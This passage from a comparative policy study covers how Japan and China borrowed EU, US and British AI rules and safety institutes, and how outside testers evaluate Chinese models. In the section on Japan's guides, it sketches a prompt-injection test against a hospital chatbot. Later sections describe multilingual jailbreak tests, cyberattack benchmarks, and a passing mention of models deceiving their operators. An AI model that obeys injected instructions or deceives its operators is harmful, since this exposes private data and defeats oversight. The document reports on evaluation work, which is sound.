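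### What China took, what it changed and who decided

Scholars adapted European ideas for a general AI law, but lawmakers have not taken them up. Like the EU's rules, the Model Law sorts AI by risk and sets duties for foundation models, but it adds prior permission, liability relief and support for open source. The evidence that it resembles the EU's rules is stronger than the evidence that it copied them. By contrast, the government openly acknowledged foreign influence when it drafted its privacy law.

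The two ministries probably took the compute threshold from American rules, added their own parameter and ranking criteria, and used all three to control exports. The added criteria cover Chinese models that the American threshold would miss.

Kahn-Freund's theory fits the different speeds of the two projects. A general law could move power from one agency to another, whereas the export list extends a system that the Ministry of Commerce already runs. Erie and Lin describe drafters who choose among several foreign models. This description fits the scholars, whose published work compares European and American law. It may also fit the ministries, but they have not disclosed which foreign rules they compared.

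The State Council decided which bills to prepare, and the scholars' drafts did not oblige it to proceed. The two ministries wrote the export list after consulting research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Work began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Two lawyers who took part said that officials adjusted some of the AI criteria to keep up with the industry. The regulated companies therefore had some influence over the criteria, but the ministries will decide whether to keep those criteria in the final list.

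## AI safety institutes and outside testing of models

Export officials can count a model's parameters, but finding out whether it can plan a cyberattack requires testing. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute to do this testing in November 2023, and the United States announced one at the same time. Japan opened its own in February 2024, and a group of Chinese experts launched a counterpart a year later.

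### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. Its three jobs were to test advanced models, do research on safety and share information with other governments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts its starting budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

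UK AISI tests models for dangerous skills. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. The testers compare models with people where they can, and they grade cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from less than a year to more than ten years.

The British institute cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before launch. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A country that copied the British institute exactly would therefore gain expertise but no new authority over developers.

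By February 2025 ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes. Canada, France and India each used a network of existing organisations instead of creating a single new one. The table compares the British institute with its counterparts in Japan and China.

| | Britain | Japan (J-AISI) | China (CnAISDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2023 | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| Form | Part of a government ministry | Secretariat in a public IT agency, under the Cabinet Office and ministries | Network of universities, laboratories and ministry institutes |
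| Staff | About 200 in March 2026 | About 30 in March 2026, some part-time | No visible staff of its own in June 2025 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, some before release | Still planned in March 2026 | None by the network; some members run their own |
| Power to demand a model or stop a release | None | None | None |

### Japan's institute

Prime Minister Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. It takes instructions from the Cabinet Office and twelve other ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry and the national police. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and four public research institutes work with J-AISI.

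J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) acknowledges drawbacks to this "virtual organization". The partners have different rules for handling information, and several layers of governance slow decisions. Limits on civil service pay also make it hard to hire AI specialists. The government's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 called for roughly doubling the staff immediately, but even then J-AISI would have less than a third of the British institute's staff.

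J-AISI cannot compel a company to answer questions. The AI Promotion Act gives the powers of inquiry to the government, and J-AISI plans to provide technical support for those investigations.

Most of its published work is guidance for companies. Its guide to evaluating AI safety, first issued in September 2024, lists ten things to check, including toxic output, false information, fairness, privacy, security and high-risk or unintended use. A second guide divides red teaming into planning, attack and reporting phases. For example, a team testing a hospital chatbot that summarises referral letters would first decide what to protect, such as patients' records. It would then attack the system, perhaps by submitting a letter with a hidden instruction to reveal another patient's file. Finally, it would report which attacks worked and propose fixes.

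J-AISI revised both guides in March 2025. Many companies lacked the expertise to turn them into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released a free, open-source tool with sample data. About ten companies joined a task force to suggest improvements.

These materials suit a hospital or a bank better than a frontier developer. J-AISI defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency, whereas the British institute concentrates on severe risks. In March 2026 J-AISI was still planning to build facilities for third-party model testing, which it hoped to use later to study the misuse of frontier AI. It signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but its description of the agreement does not mention access to unreleased models.

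In 2024 J-AISI and NIST compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, in what they call a crosswalk. They matched the main terms first and then the wider content of the two texts. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety, security and fairness, and most have a close counterpart among the ten Japanese principles. The Japanese list also includes education, fair competition and innovation, which are aims for society more than properties of an AI system.

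A Japanese company with American customers can use the crosswalk to see which of its existing practices also fit the NIST framework. But both texts are voluntary, and neither sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so aligning the two does little for frontier safety. J-AISI has since worked on a standard procedure for such comparisons that would also cover test data.

### China's network and its purpose

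The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together organisations that already worked on AI, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. CAICT organised the Chinese companies' safety commitments. The China Center for Information Industry Development has done little work on AI safety and may be there to represent industrial development.

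In 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's safety institute. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose among them, and it left existing regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with all their powers.

Singer and colleagues argue that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. It debuted at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Four months later, its website was only in English, it had no visible budget, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

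The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris also differs between its English and Chinese versions. The English version calls for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds, though both versions refer to red lines. The difference may have come from translation, but thresholds are also the part of the proposal that would most constrain developers.

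CnAISDA could still influence policy at home through its people. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, announced the launch. Yao publicly warned that AI could eliminate humanity before the organisation existed, so his concern is hard to dismiss as diplomacy. In April 2025 China's leaders held a study session on AI and called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that CnAISDA may be gaining influence.

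Both arguments can be right, because the evidence for the first is about what CnAISDA does, while the reply is about what its members may achieve. The members had access to the leadership before they formed the network, so it is hard to tell whether CnAISDA itself added anything.

### The international network's joint tests

J-AISI belongs to the international network of government institutes and took part in its second and third joint tests. The second, which Singapore's institute led in the first half of 2025, examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The testers came from Japan, Singapore, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain.

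1. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
2. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.
3. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards.
4. A second AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the language reviewed them.

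The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. Results also varied by type of harm, so a single score per language would have hidden some problems.

The AI judge was also a source of error. Its ratings did not always match those of the human reviewers, and its reliability varied by language. A low score in Japanese may therefore mean that the model behaved badly or that the judge scored its answers wrongly. The participants concluded that AI judges need testing in each language and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

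Testers also could not rely on literal translation. A prompt about an American Social Security number, for example, needs a local equivalent, such as Japan's My Number, to test the same risk. But the more testers adapt a prompt, the less certain they can be that both versions are equally difficult. Some Chinese experts and Anthropic have proposed that countries accept one another's test results, but this is harder when two tests with the same title and pass mark may differ in strictness.

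The third exercise, which the network reported in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks. The participants used both open and closed models and aimed more to improve the methods than to rank the models. Agents are harder to compare across languages because an agent can do something harmful at one step and still give a harmless final answer, so reviewers have to read the whole record of the agent's actions.

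The network's members dropped "safety" from its name at their fourth meeting, in San Diego in December 2025. They released their agreed text on evaluation at the fifth, in India in February 2026.

### China's relation to the network

China does not belong to the network, although Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages in the second exercise. The network first met in November 2024, three months before CnAISDA existed, and American politics has made it difficult for China to join since. Singer and colleagues report that policymakers in Washington are wary of helping China with skills that also have military uses, and the United States has placed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist.

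Singapore has also worked with the Beijing academy on red teaming. Yao, Xue and Concordia AI's Brian Tse serve with a Singaporean official on the steering committee for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers subjects including risk assessment and secure testing facilities. This work lets Chinese experts help shape research priorities, but it does not include them in the network's joint tests.

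### Outside tests of Chinese models

Independent tests matter more in China because companies publish so few results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a count by the American research firm SemiAnalysis. Of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released by mid-September 2026, 31 had a published safety result. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The 857 models probably include many minor versions, and companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers.

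CAICT and the industry alliance it works with have published results from their AI Safety Benchmark since 2024. They ask models questions in Chinese and score the answers on subjects such as forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics. Several CnAISDA members, including CAICT, run evaluations. Singer and colleagues write that these range from checks for content that harms China's image to tests of whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals, and that the quality of the evaluations is sometimes unclear.

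A company could give CAICT a model before release, but there is no sign that CAICT can require this. A poor score does not oblige a company to change anything. The CAC, which decides on filings, relies on separate tests. CAICT also needs companies to cooperate with its voluntary commitments, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Concordia AI uses its monitoring platform to test models from Chinese and foreign developers for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats, chemical threats and loss of control. It measures both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then combines the results into a risk index. Better safeguards lower the index, so a more capable model can score lower than a weaker one if its safeguards are much better.

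*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* gives results for 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Scores for the GPT and Claude models stayed low. Scores for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early, then fell in some areas.

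In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Developers may be focusing more on misuse, since it is easier to train a model to refuse a question about explosives than to train it not to deceive its operators. Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July. If the method also changed, the new version could account for part of the severalfold rise in risk indices that Concordia reported in August.

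Concordia tests models after developers release them, and no company or regulator has to act on its results. The results could still influence Chinese rules, since Concordia belongs to the TC260 working group on AI safety.

Foreign governments can also test many Chinese models without Beijing's permission, because the weights are open. In July 2026 the British institute published an analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed during the year and that the analysis included two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

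The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week later. Customers could already use the model, but Moonshot did not plan to publish its weights until about 27 July, so it could still withhold them.

In one test, ExploitBench, Kimi K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests as of June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

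In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Ten attempts are too few to show how often Kimi K3 would succeed. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. That one success does prove that the model can complete such an attack without human help once it has a foothold in the network. But the simulated company had no defenders and no alarms went off, so the test is weaker evidence about well-protected targets.

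UK AISI and CAISI also place models on a combined scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because the institutes estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. For the American closed models, the testers had switched off outer safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove, so the scores compare underlying ability. The public versions of the American models, which keep those safeguards, would do less, so the scores exaggerate their lead over Kimi K3.

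Neither government could make Moonshot delay the weights. The company removed cyber material from the training data of a later model, K3.1 Pro, but nothing indicates that this test was the reason. A customer or a regulator could use the findings, and the Chinese authorities could ask Moonshot about them, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did.

### What the two countries borrowed from Britain

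Japan adapted the British AI safety institute to create its own, J-AISI. Like the British institute, J-AISI is a public body with an international role and the aim of testing models, but it started with guides for ordinary businesses and postponed most of its work on frontier capabilities. This is partly because it has a small staff and must serve a dozen ministries with different interests. The Cabinet Office and the ministries decided its tasks. The Cabinet plans to double its staff, which would bring it closer to the British institute.

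In China, CnAISDA took on the diplomatic role of foreign safety institutes but not their testing work. The borrowing is well documented because Fu presented CnAISDA as the equivalent of those institutes. The initiative came from Fu, Yao, Xue and other experts with foreign contacts. They had government support, although it is unclear which ministry gave it. Erie and Lin's advice to look for the people who carry a legal model abroad is particularly useful here.

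DiMaggio and Powell's account of imitation fits how quickly Japan and China adopted the idea of AI safety institutes, before anyone could know whether such institutes reduced risk. The institutes are a weaker test of Kahn-Freund's theory, because the British institute had no power over companies that Japan or China might have resisted copying. The theory still helps explain why China chose a network, which left every existing regulator's jurisdiction intact.
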